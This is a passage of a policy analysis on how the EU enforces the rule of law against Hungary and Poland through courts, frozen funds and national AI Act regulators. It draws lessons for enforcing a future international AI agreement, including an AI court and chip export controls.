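| 5 June 2025 | The Court's adviser, the Advocate General, publishes an opinion | 48 |
| 21 April 2026 | The Court gives judgment | 58 |
| 13 October 2026 | The new parliament removes the provisions | 64 |

More than two-thirds of the wait for judgment came after the case reached the Court, so a bolder Commission could have saved only part of that time. No interim order suspended the law in the meantime. In March 2025 the government extended the law by banning public events that portrayed the same themes. De Groot believes this ban would also breach Article 2.

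The new parliament voted to remove the provisions by 139 to 51. Magyar said this would bring Hungary into line with EU rules, and Fidesz complained of EU pressure. The judgment gave a willing government a clear list of what to repeal. No one can know how Orbán would have responded, but his record on asylum suggests that the Commission would have had to start a second case.

### Judges in other countries

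National judges can also refuse to treat a drifting state's courts as equals. Under the European arrest warrant, the courts of one member hand over suspects to another with few questions asked, because each country trusts the other's courts to be fair. In 2018 an Irish judge doubted whether this trust was still justified for Poland, which wanted a man named Artur Celmer for drug trafficking. The Court of Justice answered in July of that year in a case known as *LM* (C-216/18 PPU). A judge who suspects that the requesting country's courts have lost their independence must ask two questions:

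1. Do systemic failings in those courts create a real risk that they will violate the right to a fair trial?
2. Are there substantial grounds to believe that this particular suspect will face that risk, given the suspect's situation, the alleged offence and what the requesting state says in reply?

The judge may refuse to surrender the suspect only if there is a general problem with the courts of the country requesting him and that problem would affect him individually. Judges could use the Article 7 proposal as evidence about Poland's courts in general, but the effect on an individual was much harder to show, since a government that wants to control its supreme court may have no interest in an ordinary drug trial. The Irish courts eventually ordered Celmer's surrender.

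In 2020 a court in Amsterdam asked whether it could refuse to surrender suspects to Poland without assessing the risk to each individual, because Polish judicial independence had deteriorated so badly. The Court of Justice said no. Judges may stop surrendering suspects to a whole country only after the EU's leaders have made a unanimous finding under Article 7(2) and the Council has suspended the arrest warrant system for that country. A ruling that had seemed to offer a way around the governments' vote therefore still left them to decide whether surrenders to a whole country should stop.

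Courts have rarely refused to surrender suspects to Poland, though a court in Karlsruhe did so in 2020 and the Amsterdam court did in February 2021. Surrender was probably right in most cases, because a refusal can leave a serious crime untried, which is unfair to the victims. But with so few refusals, the Polish government felt little pressure. The *LM* test protects individuals from unfair trials, and it was never likely to force a government to restore its courts.

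### Are the judges overreaching?

Critics say that European judges are deciding political questions that belong to national voters. Hungarian Conservative's *Unravelling the Tug of War* accuses the Commission and the Court of working together to turn the EU into a federal state, and points out that the Court rarely sides with a member in disputes about sovereignty. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Commission chooses which cases to bring and settles most disputes before they reach the Court. Resistance also comes from countries whose governments are not backsliding. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court, which is widely accepted as independent, declared that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in a ruling on central-bank bond purchases.

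In court, Hungary based the complaint on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires the EU to respect its members' national identities. The Court replied that the article protects only identities consistent with the Article 2 values, and that the duties these values impose can't vary between countries. On this reading, a state can use its identity to defend an unusual constitution or school system, but not a serious attack on a minority.

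Martijn van den Brink makes a more difficult criticism in Verfassungsblog's *A Constitutional Court without a Constitutional Compass* (2026). He argues that constitutional judgments are always partly political, and that the Court should have admitted this and defended its choice instead of pretending that the answer followed from the text. The drafting notes it cited refer to Article 7 as the way to enforce the values in Article 2, which helps Hungary's argument. The Court also used two incompatible tests. The non-regression principle forbids any weakening of those values, while the test for a breach of Article 2 sets a much higher bar. Van den Brink borrows the phrase "high risk, low gain" to describe the Court's reliance on Article 2, because the law was already illegal on other grounds.

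Lucia Serena Rossi, a former judge of the Court, defends the judgment in SIEPS's *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU*. She argues that every member accepted the values when it ratified the Lisbon Treaty, so the Court is holding Hungary to a commitment it made. In her view, the high threshold for a breach protects national sovereignty by excluding ordinary disputes, but she wants later rulings to define it more precisely. Rossi also thinks that only Article 2 allowed the judges to treat the separate measures as parts of one deliberate strategy. She asks how the other EU institutions could deny a clear risk under Article 7 once the Court has found a breach this serious.

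Van den Brink is right that the Court did not need Article 2 to condemn this law. But Rossi's point about strategy matters more for drift, because a careful government spreads its changes over many laws, each of which it can defend on its own. Slootmaeckers, in *The European Court of Justice's Hungary judgement*, adds that a ruling on market rules alone would have let governments discriminate as long as they chose their words carefully. The Court could lose authority if it rules on Article 2 often or explains those rulings badly. Sixteen governments supported it this time, and a court without that support might have been wiser to keep to the narrower grounds.

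The new rule will still miss the early stages of drift, before a government has committed a manifest or particularly serious breach. Schuler and Harvey (2025), in *A New Approach to Constitutional Crisis Prevention*, observe that courts can enforce Article 2 only after a violation, and see this as one reason litigation often fails to stop backsliding. They propose reading Article 2 as a duty to act against grave and foreseeable threats. Courts could then hear cases earlier, but judges would have to predict what a government or its opponents will do, which would make the complaint about political judging harder to answer.

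### What an AI court would need

The Commission can already bring an infringement action in the EU's Court of Justice against a member that fails to apply the AI Act. A wider AI agreement would have to create a similar court, and the members would have to accept its jurisdiction in advance, with no right to opt out when a case goes badly. States rarely agree to this. The International Court of Justice can normally hear a dispute only if both sides have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it.

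The judges would also have to outlast the governments that appointed them. Judges at the Court of Justice serve renewable six-year terms, and Orbán remained in power for longer than two of them. The Court stayed independent of him mainly because each country nominates only one of its 27 judges. The judges also deliberate in secret and publish no dissents, which makes it hard for a government to punish its own nominee. In an agreement run by two or three powers, each might name a third or half of the judges. Long, non-renewable terms would help. So would the EU's rule that judges stay until their successors arrive, because without it a state could close the court by refusing to fill vacancies.

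Speed would be the hardest requirement to meet. The Court took 40 months to decide the Hungarian values case, and in that time developers can replace their most capable models several times. It issued the first Białowieża order in a week, which is more promising. An AI court could work mostly through interim orders that require a state to hold back a model or restore a skipped test while the judges consider the full case. It would need advance notice of releases and technical staff who could assess a model within days, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them and the court cannot recall them.

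The court would then have to make a powerful state obey. The Commission could collect its fines by deducting them from money it owed Hungary and Poland, but an AI body with no budget would have no payments to deduct from. A fine of a million euros a day would hardly deter a government that thinks it is racing for a decisive technology.

The approach in *LM* may be easier to copy, because it needs neither a fine nor a vote. If the members of an AI agreement accepted each other's safety tests, their courts or regulators could stop accepting results from a testing body that had lost its independence, and ask for a fresh test before a model entered their own market. To have much effect, they would need the power to reject all of that body's results, whereas European judges cannot reject all Polish arrest warrants. This could work well against a country with a small AI industry, but a state that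 depends on another's models would lose access to a model each time it refused a result.

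## Withholding money and access to technology

Hungary could bear a fine of €1 million a day, but by April 2026 the EU was also withholding about €18 billion from it, as much as the fine would cost in fifty years. This practice, called conditionality, makes money or another benefit depend on meeting stated standards, and a single government friendly to Hungary could not block it.

### The EU's funding levers

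The conditionality regulation (2020/2092) covers the whole EU budget. To use it, the Commission must show that a government has breached the rule of law and that the breach harms the budget, or seriously risks harming it, in a fairly direct way. The Commission writes to the government, considers its reply and proposes a measure, such as suspending payments. The Council then decides by qualified majority, which here means at least 15 of the 27 states, together representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The government must still pay the people and organisations the EU was funding, so that the loss falls on the state.

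Because the regulation is tied to the EU budget, it can be used against a government that steers EU-funded contracts to its friends and controls the prosecutors who might investigate, but it is of little use against one that takes over the public broadcasters. Skóra (2025), in *What future for rule of law protection?*, points out that the regulation's purpose was to protect the EU's financial interests, not to prevent breaches of the rule of law as such. The EU has used it against Hungary, mainly over corruption and public procurement, but never against Poland.

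The pandemic recovery fund, created in 2021, pays governments for completing milestones in a plan agreed with the EU. Hungary's plan has 368 milestones and targets, according to Maurice. Twenty-seven of these are "super-milestones" on corruption, procurement, the courts and auditing, and Hungary could not receive any regular payment until it had met them all. Its share of the fund was €10.4 billion, or 5.3 percent of its yearly output.

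Cohesion funds, which mostly support the EU's poorer regions, have a separate condition. A state must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when it spends them, and the Commission decides whether it does. In 2022 the Commission approved ten Hungarian programmes but suspended payment because of problems with judicial independence, academic freedom, asylum and the law restricting LGBTI content. It did not have to show that any of these problems endangered the budget.

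These rules also differ in what happens if nobody acts. Under the conditionality regulation, money flows until the Council votes to stop it. The Commission withholds recovery and cohesion money until it is satisfied, so delay hurts the government waiting for the money. The Commission wanted a similar advantage in the conditionality regulation. Its 2018 draft would have put each sanction into effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejected it within a month, but the final version requires a majority in favour.

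### Getting past the veto

Hungary and Poland could not protect each other under the conditionality regulation as they had under Article 7, because together they have only about a tenth of the EU's population. In the bad year of the earlier voting example, each of the other 26 governments had an even chance of shielding the offender, and a four-fifths vote succeeded only about once in 800 attempts. Under the same odds, a vote to withhold money, which needs 15 governments, would succeed about 28 percent of the time, ignoring the population requirement. The lower threshold also makes it easier to punish a loyal member, which is a good reason to insist on a real link to the budget.

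The two governments could not vote the regulation down, so in November 2020 they blocked the EU's seven-year budget and the recovery fund, both of which needed unanimity. EU leaders won their consent in December by promising that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on it. The regulation took effect in January 2021, but the Commission waited. The Parliament sued the Commission for inaction that year and later withdrew the case, according to CEPS (2026).

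On 16 February 2022 the Court dismissed Hungary's and Poland's challenges to the regulation (cases C-156/21 and C-157/21). They had argued that a budget law could not be used to protect the rule of law, that this one evaded Article 7, and that "the rule of law" was too vague to enforce. The Court answered that the budget depends on trust between member states, and that nobody can be sure a government is spending EU money properly if its courts and prosecutors are not independent. It found that the regulation has a different purpose from Article 7. The EU may use it only to protect the budget and must lift the measures once the budget is safe, even if the breach of the rule of law continues. The Court also held that member states knew well enough what the rule of law required, because the idea came from their own constitutional traditions.

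After the ruling, the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, called on the Commission to apply the regulation swiftly, BusinessNow.mt reported. The Commission opened the case against Hungary on 27 April 2022, three weeks after Orbán won another election. The Council first suspended money that December, almost two years after the regulation took effect.

### How much Hungary lost

In December 2022 the Council suspended about €6.3 billion, 55 percent of the money in three cohesion programmes. It also barred new EU grants to the public-interest trusts that ran many Hungarian universities, often with politicians close to Fidesz on their boards. In the same month the Commission approved cohesion programmes worth about €22 billion, including the suspended €6.3 billion, but used the fundamental-rights condition to block most payments.

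Later totals differ because money expired and because analysts counted different things. Skóra's figures for July 2025 add up to €19.3 billion. Maurice gives about €18 billion for April 2026, and most of the difference is the €1 billion in cohesion money that Hungary lost at the end of 2025. In June, Euronews' *Hungary submits revised EU recovery plan as MEPs demand transparency* (2026) put the frozen funds at €16.4 billion. The Commission had offered the new government the same sum in May, so this is probably the amount Hungary could still hope to collect.

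| Count | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Council decision, December 2022 | €6.3 billion | Part of three cohesion programmes, under the conditionality regulation |
| Skóra, July 2025 | €19.3 billion | €9.7 billion in cohesion funds and €9.6 billion in recovery money |
| Maurice, April 2026 | About €18 billion | Mainly cohesion funds and recovery money |
| Euronews, June 2026 | €16.4 billion | The sum on offer to the new government |
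| Expired by April 2026 | About €2 billion | €1 billion in cohesion funds at the end of 2024 and again at the end of 2025 |

The expired money cannot be recovered, because EU budget rules cancel a year's suspended allocation if the state has not met the conditions by the end of the second year after it. Subtracting the lost €2 billion from the original €6.3 billion leaves a little over €4 billion. This is consistent with the €4.2 billion that *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* (Freund, 2026) reports was still frozen under the regulation in early October 2026. The EU released that money later that month.

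Some of the largest totals cited for the money withheld from Hungary include its €17.4 billion share of SAFE, an EU programme of defence loans. That money was also on hold in April, but Maurice notes that the delay was not formally connected to the rule of law. The recovery fund had the firmest deadline, because governments had to finish their milestones by 31 August 2026. In April the Commission had not yet assessed any of Hungary's. If Orbán had stayed in office and changed nothing, Hungary would have lost nearly all of the €10.4 billion within months.

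### The target bargains back

Hungary kept its veto over foreign policy, taxation and enlargement, and used it to bargain over EU funds. In December 2022 it was blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a global minimum tax on companies. It dropped both vetoes as part of a package in which the other governments approved its recovery plan and cut the proposed suspension of its funds from €7.5 billion to €6.3 billion.

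Verfassungsblog's *Three Readings of One Decision* (2026), by Joanna Demopoulou, describes a larger release a year later. On 13 December 2023 the Commission announced that Hungary had met the condition on judicial independence, which made about €10.2 billion in cohesion money available. EU leaders were about to meet to discuss opening membership talks with Ukraine and giving it €50 billion in aid, and they expected Hungary to block both. At the summit Orbán left the room so that the others could approve the talks, then vetoed the aid the following night, but he withdrew the veto six weeks later. The Commission said it had judged the Hungarian reforms on their merits, and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, denied any link.

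The Parliament did not believe this. In March 2024 it asked the Court of Justice to annul the release, in case C-225/24. Members from several parties called the approval a bargaining chip, according to Casert, in *EU parliament opens a court case over the decision to release funds*. On 12 February 2026 the Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, recommended annulment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026) summarises her reasons:

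- The Commission released the money before the required reforms were in force or in use.
- It failed to assess properly the independence of the supreme court, appointments to the Constitutional Court, and whether judges could freely refer questions to the EU court.
- It did not deal adequately with later laws that could undo the reforms.
- It gave no explanation for departing from its own conditions, and it owed one to EU citizens as well as to Hungary.

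She rejected the claim that the Commission had misused its powers, because the Parliament had not substantiated it well enough.

The Court had not yet ruled in late May 2026, and Demopoulou then expected a judgment towards the end of the year. eucrim's *Case C-225/24* lists the application and the Opinion but no judgment. Annulment would not necessarily freeze the money again or force Hungary to repay it, according to Telex's *Commission's 2023 decision to unfreeze billions for Hungary should be 'annulled'* (2026). Daily News Hungary's *Orbán calls repayment ‘absurd’* reported his objection to the idea of repaying the money.

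Demopoulou thinks critics of the release are asking for something impossible, because someone has to judge whether a reform is good enough and that judgment will always be partly political. The Commission's discretion also allowed the EU to act without unanimity. She treats the release as an exercise of discretion under the conditionality regulation. The Commission was actually applying the cohesion-fund rules, but her point holds for both. If the Court follows Ćapeta, the Commission will keep its discretion but will have to publish its reasons and defend them in court, which will probably make it slower and more cautious.

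Publishing reasons would not remove the source of the bargaining, which was the EU's need for Hungary's vote on Ukraine. Nobody has proved that the Commission traded the money for that vote, and the Parliament's lawyers failed to persuade Ćapeta that it did. But twice in two years, money moved towards Hungary in the month when its vetoes mattered most. A government watching this could reasonably conclude that vetoes help to secure money, whatever the Commission intended.

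### Did the money change anything?

Withholding money clearly led to new laws, but it is much less clear that it led either government to give up power. A concession is real if it stops the government from getting the result it wanted before, and otherwise it is only formal.

Most of Hungary's concessions look formal on this test. In 2022 the government set up an anti-corruption body, the Integrity Authority, to monitor the spending of EU money. In 2023 it gave more powers to the National Judicial Council, a body of judges meant to check the political management of the courts. Skóra reports that the Commission found the anti-corruption measures had too little effect. According to Wahl, the European Parliament was still complaining in November 2025 that the anti-corruption body faced obstacles in its work and that the government was systematically weakening the judicial council. A month later,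 Hungarian civil society groups described the government's approach to the EU's conditions as "ticking-the-box" at best.

Orbán conceded much less on the policies that mattered most to Fidesz. He kept the asylum rules and extended the law on LGBTI content while that law was costing Hungary access to funds. In September 2025, according to Wahl, the Commission let Hungary regroup €545 million of frozen cohesion money under new programmes but did not pay it, because the condition on academic freedom remained unmet. Some members of the European Parliament worried that these programmes' conditions would be easier for Hungary to meet.

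Poland had more to lose, with €137 billion frozen by Maurice's count, and its concessions went somewhat further. In November 2022 the chamber that had replaced the Disciplinary Chamber let Igor Tuleya, a judge known for criticising the government, return to work. In early 2023 the governing party passed a bill to move disciplinary cases to a different court, as the Commission had wanted. The president sent the bill to the Constitutional Tribunal, where it was still waiting at the October election. The government had packed that tribunal, but by then the judges were too divided to hear the case. A government may therefore agree to change a law to recover its funds after it has lost control of the bodies it captured.

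The effect on voters may have been larger. Péter Magyar campaigned on recovering the EU money, and Maurice notes that his party presented restoring the rule of law partly as a way to unlock it. Donald Tusk had made a similar promise in Poland in 2023, and both men won. Linking the money to the rule of law gave voters who cared little about judicial councils a practical reason to care about them. Orbán also constantly presented himself as a victim and still lost, which counts against the fear that sanctions would simply help him do so.

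But we can't tell from two elections whether the money decided either of them. High inflation hurt governing parties across Europe in these years, and Hungarians also had reasons to be angry about corruption and public services. The freeze may also have worked without changing anyone's mind. In Kelemen's account of the authoritarian equilibrium, EU subsidies help a backsliding government reward its friends, so withholding them leaves it less to hand out. The EU released some of the money in December 2023, more than two years before Hungarians voted.

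Skóra concludes that only financial sanctions put real pressure on the governments concerned. That seems right as a comparison with dialogue and Article 7. But the pressure worked best alongside an election that the opposition could win, and an AI agreement could not count on one in every member state.

### Chips for Peace

An AI agreement has no cohesion funds to withhold, but it might control access to chips, cloud computing and advanced models. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, proposed building a regime around this in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name refers to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology under safeguards against military use. States that joined O'Keefe's arrangement would make three commitments:

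- They would regulate their own most advanced AI to protect public safety and global security.
- They would share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out.
- They would work together to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, for example with export controls on chips and cloud computing.

The plan relies on a very concentrated supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Chips are also physical objects that officials can count. The benefit would be more closely connected to the condition than in the EU, because a developer would need the chips that the regime withholds to train a dangerous model.

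American policy soon moved away from this idea. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies fairly free access to advanced chips, capped sales to most other countries and kept a near-total ban on sales to rivals such as China. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May, just before companies had to start complying, and began negotiating country by country, offering large deals to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. By June 2026 the government was also applying export controls to AI models.

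Washington has repeatedly used access to chips as leverage, but for other purposes. The Biden rule made access depend mainly on alliances and secure data centres, and the later deals made it depend more on commerce and diplomacy. Neither required the buyer to run the kind of safety regulation that O'Keefe had in mind. A member of his regime could have lost its chips in a trade dispute even if it had kept every safety commitment, and one that broke them all could have kept its supply by agreeing to invest in the United States.

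How quickly a cutoff takes effect would also depend on the benefit. EU money arrives in instalments, so the Commission can stop the next one. Chips keep working for years after delivery, and a government that expects a cutoff can stockpile them. A supplier can withdraw access to cloud computing and models that run on its own servers the same day by closing an account, but that would also cut off hospitals and researchers who had no part in their government's decision. A state might turn to models whose weights anyone can download, or to another supplier. Hungary similarly borrowed €1 billion from Chinese banks in 2024, though this replaced only a small part of what the EU was withholding.

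### When the offender is the supplier

The enforcement model of Downs and colleagues can include a withheld benefit. Let B be the value to a state, in each period, of the money or technology that the others would take away. Cheating does not pay as long as

T − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) × (C − N + B)

When a government has drifted so far that it no longer values the agreement, C − N is zero and only B restrains it. Suppose the others would withhold the benefit for four years and δ is 0.95. The sum of the δ terms is about 3.5, so B must be worth at least 28 percent of the one-time temptation. If the government thinks it has an even chance of bargaining its way out before it loses anything, B must be twice as large, about 57 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why releasing the benefit early weakens the threat for every later case.

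For a country that imports its chips and rents its computing from abroad, B could be very large. The threat of being cut off might keep even a government that disliked the rules complying, provided the supplier was willing to carry it out. For the United States, B would be close to zero, because the other members cannot withhold American chips and models from it. Trying to cut ties would hurt them more than it would hurt the United States.

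The EU has never had to withhold money from a large net contributor to its budget. Hungary and Poland received far more from the budget than they paid in. Germany, the largest net contributor, would lose much less if the EU withheld its cohesion funds, and the other members would worry about losing Germany's payments.

America's partners have some leverage. The Netherlands could in theory stop ASML from supplying the factories that make American chips, and Taiwan could stop TSMC from making them. But ASML's most advanced machines depend on a light source made in California, and both governments rely on American military support. The EU could close its market to models that had not been tested for safety, which would cost American companies revenue. But European companies would lose access to those models and would probably lobby against the ban within weeks.

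An AI regime could also try to commit the supplier before the supplier's goals change. The EU does this with its own contributors by setting its budget limits for seven years at a time, and a member that stops paying its share breaks EU law. A chip-producing country could similarly promise several years of supply, but a later government might cancel the promise, and no court could force it to deliver the chips. Delivering the chips in advance would protect buyers from a change in the supplier's goals, but those chips could then no longer be withheld from a buyer that stopped sharing the regime's goals.

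## National AI regulators under a government that opposes the rules

The EU can put outside pressure on a government through votes, lawsuits and frozen funds, but the AI Act also depends on regulators inside each country. A government that opposes the rules can choose those regulators' leaders and set their budgets. In an early test in 2025, Hungary's parliament let the police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches, and no regulator stepped in.

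### Who enforces the AI Act

Under the AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning software put to a particular use, such as ranking job applicants or matching faces. Only the Commission's AI Office may enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of work. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, reports researchers' concern that enforcement is still mainly national and could therefore be uneven.

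Each country needs at least two authorities. The notifying authority approves the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale, and the market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market. The latter can order corrections, impose fines, and demand a company's documents, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. A European AI Board, with one representative from each member state, coordinates this work but can only advise.

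### A weaker guarantee of independence

Article 70 of the Act requires these authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and requires governments to give them enough money, staff and expertise. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives data protection authorities much more detailed protection.

| | AI authorities (Article 70) | Data protection authorities (GDPR) |
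|---|---|---|
| Standard | Independent, impartial and unbiased | "Complete independence" |
| Instructions from the government | No express ban | Forbidden |
| Term of office | No rule | At least four years |
| Dismissal | No rule | Only for serious misconduct or loss of the required qualifications |
| Budget | Adequate resources | Adequate resources and a separate public budget |

Hungary's experience shows why the rules on terms and dismissal matter. András Jóri began a six-year term as its data protection supervisor in September 2008. Orbán's government replaced the office with a new authority on 1 January 2012 and ended Jóri's term almost three years early. The Commission sued, and in April 2014 the Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12) that this broke EU law. The Court held that a state may reorganise its regulator but must let the supervisor serve the full term,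 because the threat of early removal could push supervisors into "prior compliance" with the government's wishes. By the time of the ruling, only five months of Jóri's term remained, and he did not get the job back.

That judgment rested on a requirement of complete independence, which Article 70 does not contain, so the head of an AI authority removed in the same way would have a weaker case. In an earlier case about German data protection authorities, the Court said that an independent public body normally acts free of instructions and pressure. Judges could interpret Article 70 the same way. But governments could answer that product-safety inspectors have long worked inside ministries, and that the article is mainly meant to ensure independence from companies.

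The Act makes an exception where the state is likely to be the user. A data protection authority, or another equally independent body, must supervise high-risk systems for policing, border control and the courts. In Hungary the obvious candidate is the authority that replaced Jóri's office.

### Slow or unwilling?

Many governments, including Germany's, missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. The Commission publishes a list of each country's single point of contact for the Act, and by Marcelin's count it had entries for eight of the 27 members in March 2026. It still had eight in April, and three of those were awaiting a final national decision. It is unclear how many governments have finished naming their authorities since then.

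Most of the blank entries seem to reflect slowness rather than opposition. They included Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Sweden, which are not usually grouped with Orbán's Hungary. A government has to divide the work among several existing regulators and then usually needs a new law. The list also undercounts, because the Commission was still considering some notifications. Denmark's entry was blank even though it had passed its law before the deadline.

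Hungary's entry was blank too, although the country had named an authority. A law and a decree of late October 2025 gave market surveillance to the minister responsible for enterprise development, at that time the minister for the national economy. This put a member of Orbán's cabinet in charge of enforcing the Act in Hungary. Because the role belongs to the office, a change of government gives it to a new minister without making it more independent. It is unclear whether Magyar's government has moved the role elsewhere since taking over in May 2026.

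A government can put a minister in charge without acting in bad faith. Ireland's entry on the Commission's list is also a minister, and Ireland has not been dismantling its courts. The arrangement works as long as the government wants the rules enforced, but offers no protection if that changes. The number of authorities designated is therefore a poor measure of drift. Orbán's government had a law and an authority in place while Germany's entry was still blank. A better sign is what an authority does when its own government may be breaking the rules.

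### Facial recognition at Pride marches

On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament amended three laws within 24 hours and without public debate. It banned gatherings that portray or promote homosexuality or gender change, citing the child-protection law that the Court of Justice later condemned. It made taking part in one a petty offence, punishable by a fine. It also let the police use facial recognition for every petty offence, including jaywalking. Previously, they could use it only for petty offences that carried a possible jail term. The changes took effect on 15 April, ten weeks after the AI Act's ban on certain uses of facial recognition did.

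In May four civil-liberties groups published a legal analysis, EDRi's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025). (EDRi, or European Digital Rights, is a network of digital-rights organisations.) The analysis describes how the police match a face. The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences holds a register of facial templates made from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences. In the ordinary procedure, two of the institute's experts must independently agree on a match. For petty offences the police can use a faster route, called automatic comparison:

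1. The police connect directly to the institute's system and send it a still image.
2. The system turns the face into a template and returns codes for the five closest matches in the register.
3. The police decide which of the five might be the suspect and ask a government database for that person's photograph.

The groups argue that this breaches Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, which forbids the police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places. The article allows exceptions only for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or tracing a suspect in a listed serious crime, and none covers a petty offence.

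The difficult part is deciding whether an identification is "real-time". Under the Act, it is real-time if the police capture the face, compare it and identify the person without a significant delay. The Commission's guidelines add that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. EDRi reads Hungarian law as allowing the police to film a march, open petty-offence proceedings on the spot and query the register while the march is still going on, since the law does not require them to wait.

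The government's defenders could answer that the system compares single still images and does not scan a live video feed. The groups had inferred the procedure from the text of the law and had sent the police a freedom-of-information request to check it. A bigger problem for the groups is that Article 5 bans a use, while the Hungarian law only makes that use possible. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, so a court would probably consider what the police did on the day. If officers ran the pictures through the system a week later, the Act would class it as high-risk instead of banning it, and the rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply in 2025.

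Hungary might also have argued that the ban covers only the policing of crimes, and that joining a banned march was a petty offence. The groups have strong grounds to reject this argument, because Hungarian data law treats the policing of petty offences as law enforcement and European human-rights judges treat punishments for unlawful assembly as criminal. Organising a banned gathering is also a crime in Hungary, with a sentence of up to a year, and footage of a march shows organisers and participants together.

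The groups seem right that the law was meant to frighten people away and that the Act was meant to prevent this. It is much less certain whether the police broke Article 5. The Act's test also fits demonstrations badly, because the threat of identification deters people equally whether the match takes ten minutes or ten days. The groups' other argument, that the law violates EU data protection rules for the police, does not depend on timing and might have been easier to win.

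### What the authorities did

Large crowds joined Budapest Pride in June 2025 despite the law. The city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, had declared the march a city event to avoid the ban, but the police banned it anyway. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, publicly called on Hungary to let it go ahead. The organisers estimated that 350,000 to 400,000 people marched, while ECNL, one of the groups behind the legal analysis, gives a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 in *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*. Either figure would make it the largest Pride in the country's history.

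In September the police banned the Pride march in Pécs, a southern city, saying that the pink triangle, a symbol of gay victims of the Holocaust, displayed homosexuality. About 10,000 people marched there on 4 October. ECNL reports that people saw facial recognition vans at both events, but this does not prove that the police ran anyone's face through the register. At the time, Hungary had not yet named the authority to enforce the AI Act.

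After the Budapest march, the authorities said they would not fine participants, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Hungary*. The marchers therefore had no fines to contest, and contesting one would have been the simplest way to get a judge to examine how the police identified people. Prosecutors pursued the organisers instead. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records that the police questioned Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised the Pécs march, as a criminal suspect on 28 October, and recommended charges against Karácsony on 11 December. Prosecutors charged both men early in 2026.

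Czene (2026) reports in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* that the prosecutors had dropped both cases by late June 2026. They did so because the Court of Justice's April judgment on the child-protection law had removed the legal basis for banning the marches. The AI Act played no part in the decision, and no court ruled on the facial recognition.

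The Commission apparently never acted on Hungary's use of facial recognition, although more than 40 organisations had signed an open letter asking it to investigate. A year after the amendments, ECNL wrote that the practice "remains unchallenged", and there is no sign that the Commission has opened an infringement action since. The Commission did bring the case that undid the march ban, but it filed that case in December 2022, more than two years before parliament passed the ban.

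Budapest Pride took place again on 27 June 2026, and this time the police did not object, although the clause they had used to ban it a year earlier was still in force. They gave no reasons. Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at TASZ, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, told Czene that the police could have cited the Court's judgment, as the prosecutors had. Hegyi suspected that Orbán had ordered the ban in 2025 and that nobody gave such an order in 2026. If so, the police were following the government more than the law, and another government could get them to ban the march again.

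### What remains on the books

Brussels Signal (2026) reported in May that Magyar's new interior minister, Gábor Pósfai, had said Pride "must be made possible" but that rewriting the assembly rules was not an immediate priority. In June Magyar said the government was ready to amend the law if civil groups thought it necessary, according to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026). Nine days later six groups told him it was necessary. They asked parliament to repeal the march ban and the new fines in the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026). They also asked for a return to the earlier limits on facial recognition, followed by a public consultation on which offences justify its use.

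Parliament did part of this in October 2026 by removing the restrictions on LGBTI content from the child-protection law. The revised law targets content that could seriously impair a child's development, according to Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026). The march ban relied on those restrictions, so it now has little left to refer to.

The facial recognition clause is in a different act and never depended on them. It was in force in June 2026, and there is no sign that parliament has repealed it since. It covers every petty offence, so it is useful to police under any government, which may be why it has outlasted the policy it was written for. If it stays, Hungarian police will still be able to identify marchers, even under a government that respects the right to march.

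### What others can do when a regulator fails

The AI Act's Union safeguard procedure gives other countries a way to intervene. It begins when a national authority finds that a system is dangerous or breaks the rules. The company gets at most 15 working days to correct the system. If the company fails to do so, the authority can restrict the system on its own territory and must notify the Commission and the other states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries' authorities must restrict the system too.

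If someone objects, the Commission decides within six months of the notification, or within 60 days for a banned practice. Its decision binds every member state. Suppose a company sells employers software that reads workers' emotions from their faces, which the Act generally forbids. Lithuania's authority orders the software off the market, and Hungary's objects because the company is Hungarian. The Commission could settle the dispute within 60 days, and if it sided with Lithuania, Hungary would have to withdraw the software too.

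The procedure therefore works fairly well when a regulator is passive and the product crosses borders. But it starts only after some authority has imposed a restriction. If Hungary's authority ignores the Hungarian police's use of a system, there is no measure for anyone to object to. Lithuania's authority cannot begin a case itself either, because the police use the system only in Hungary.

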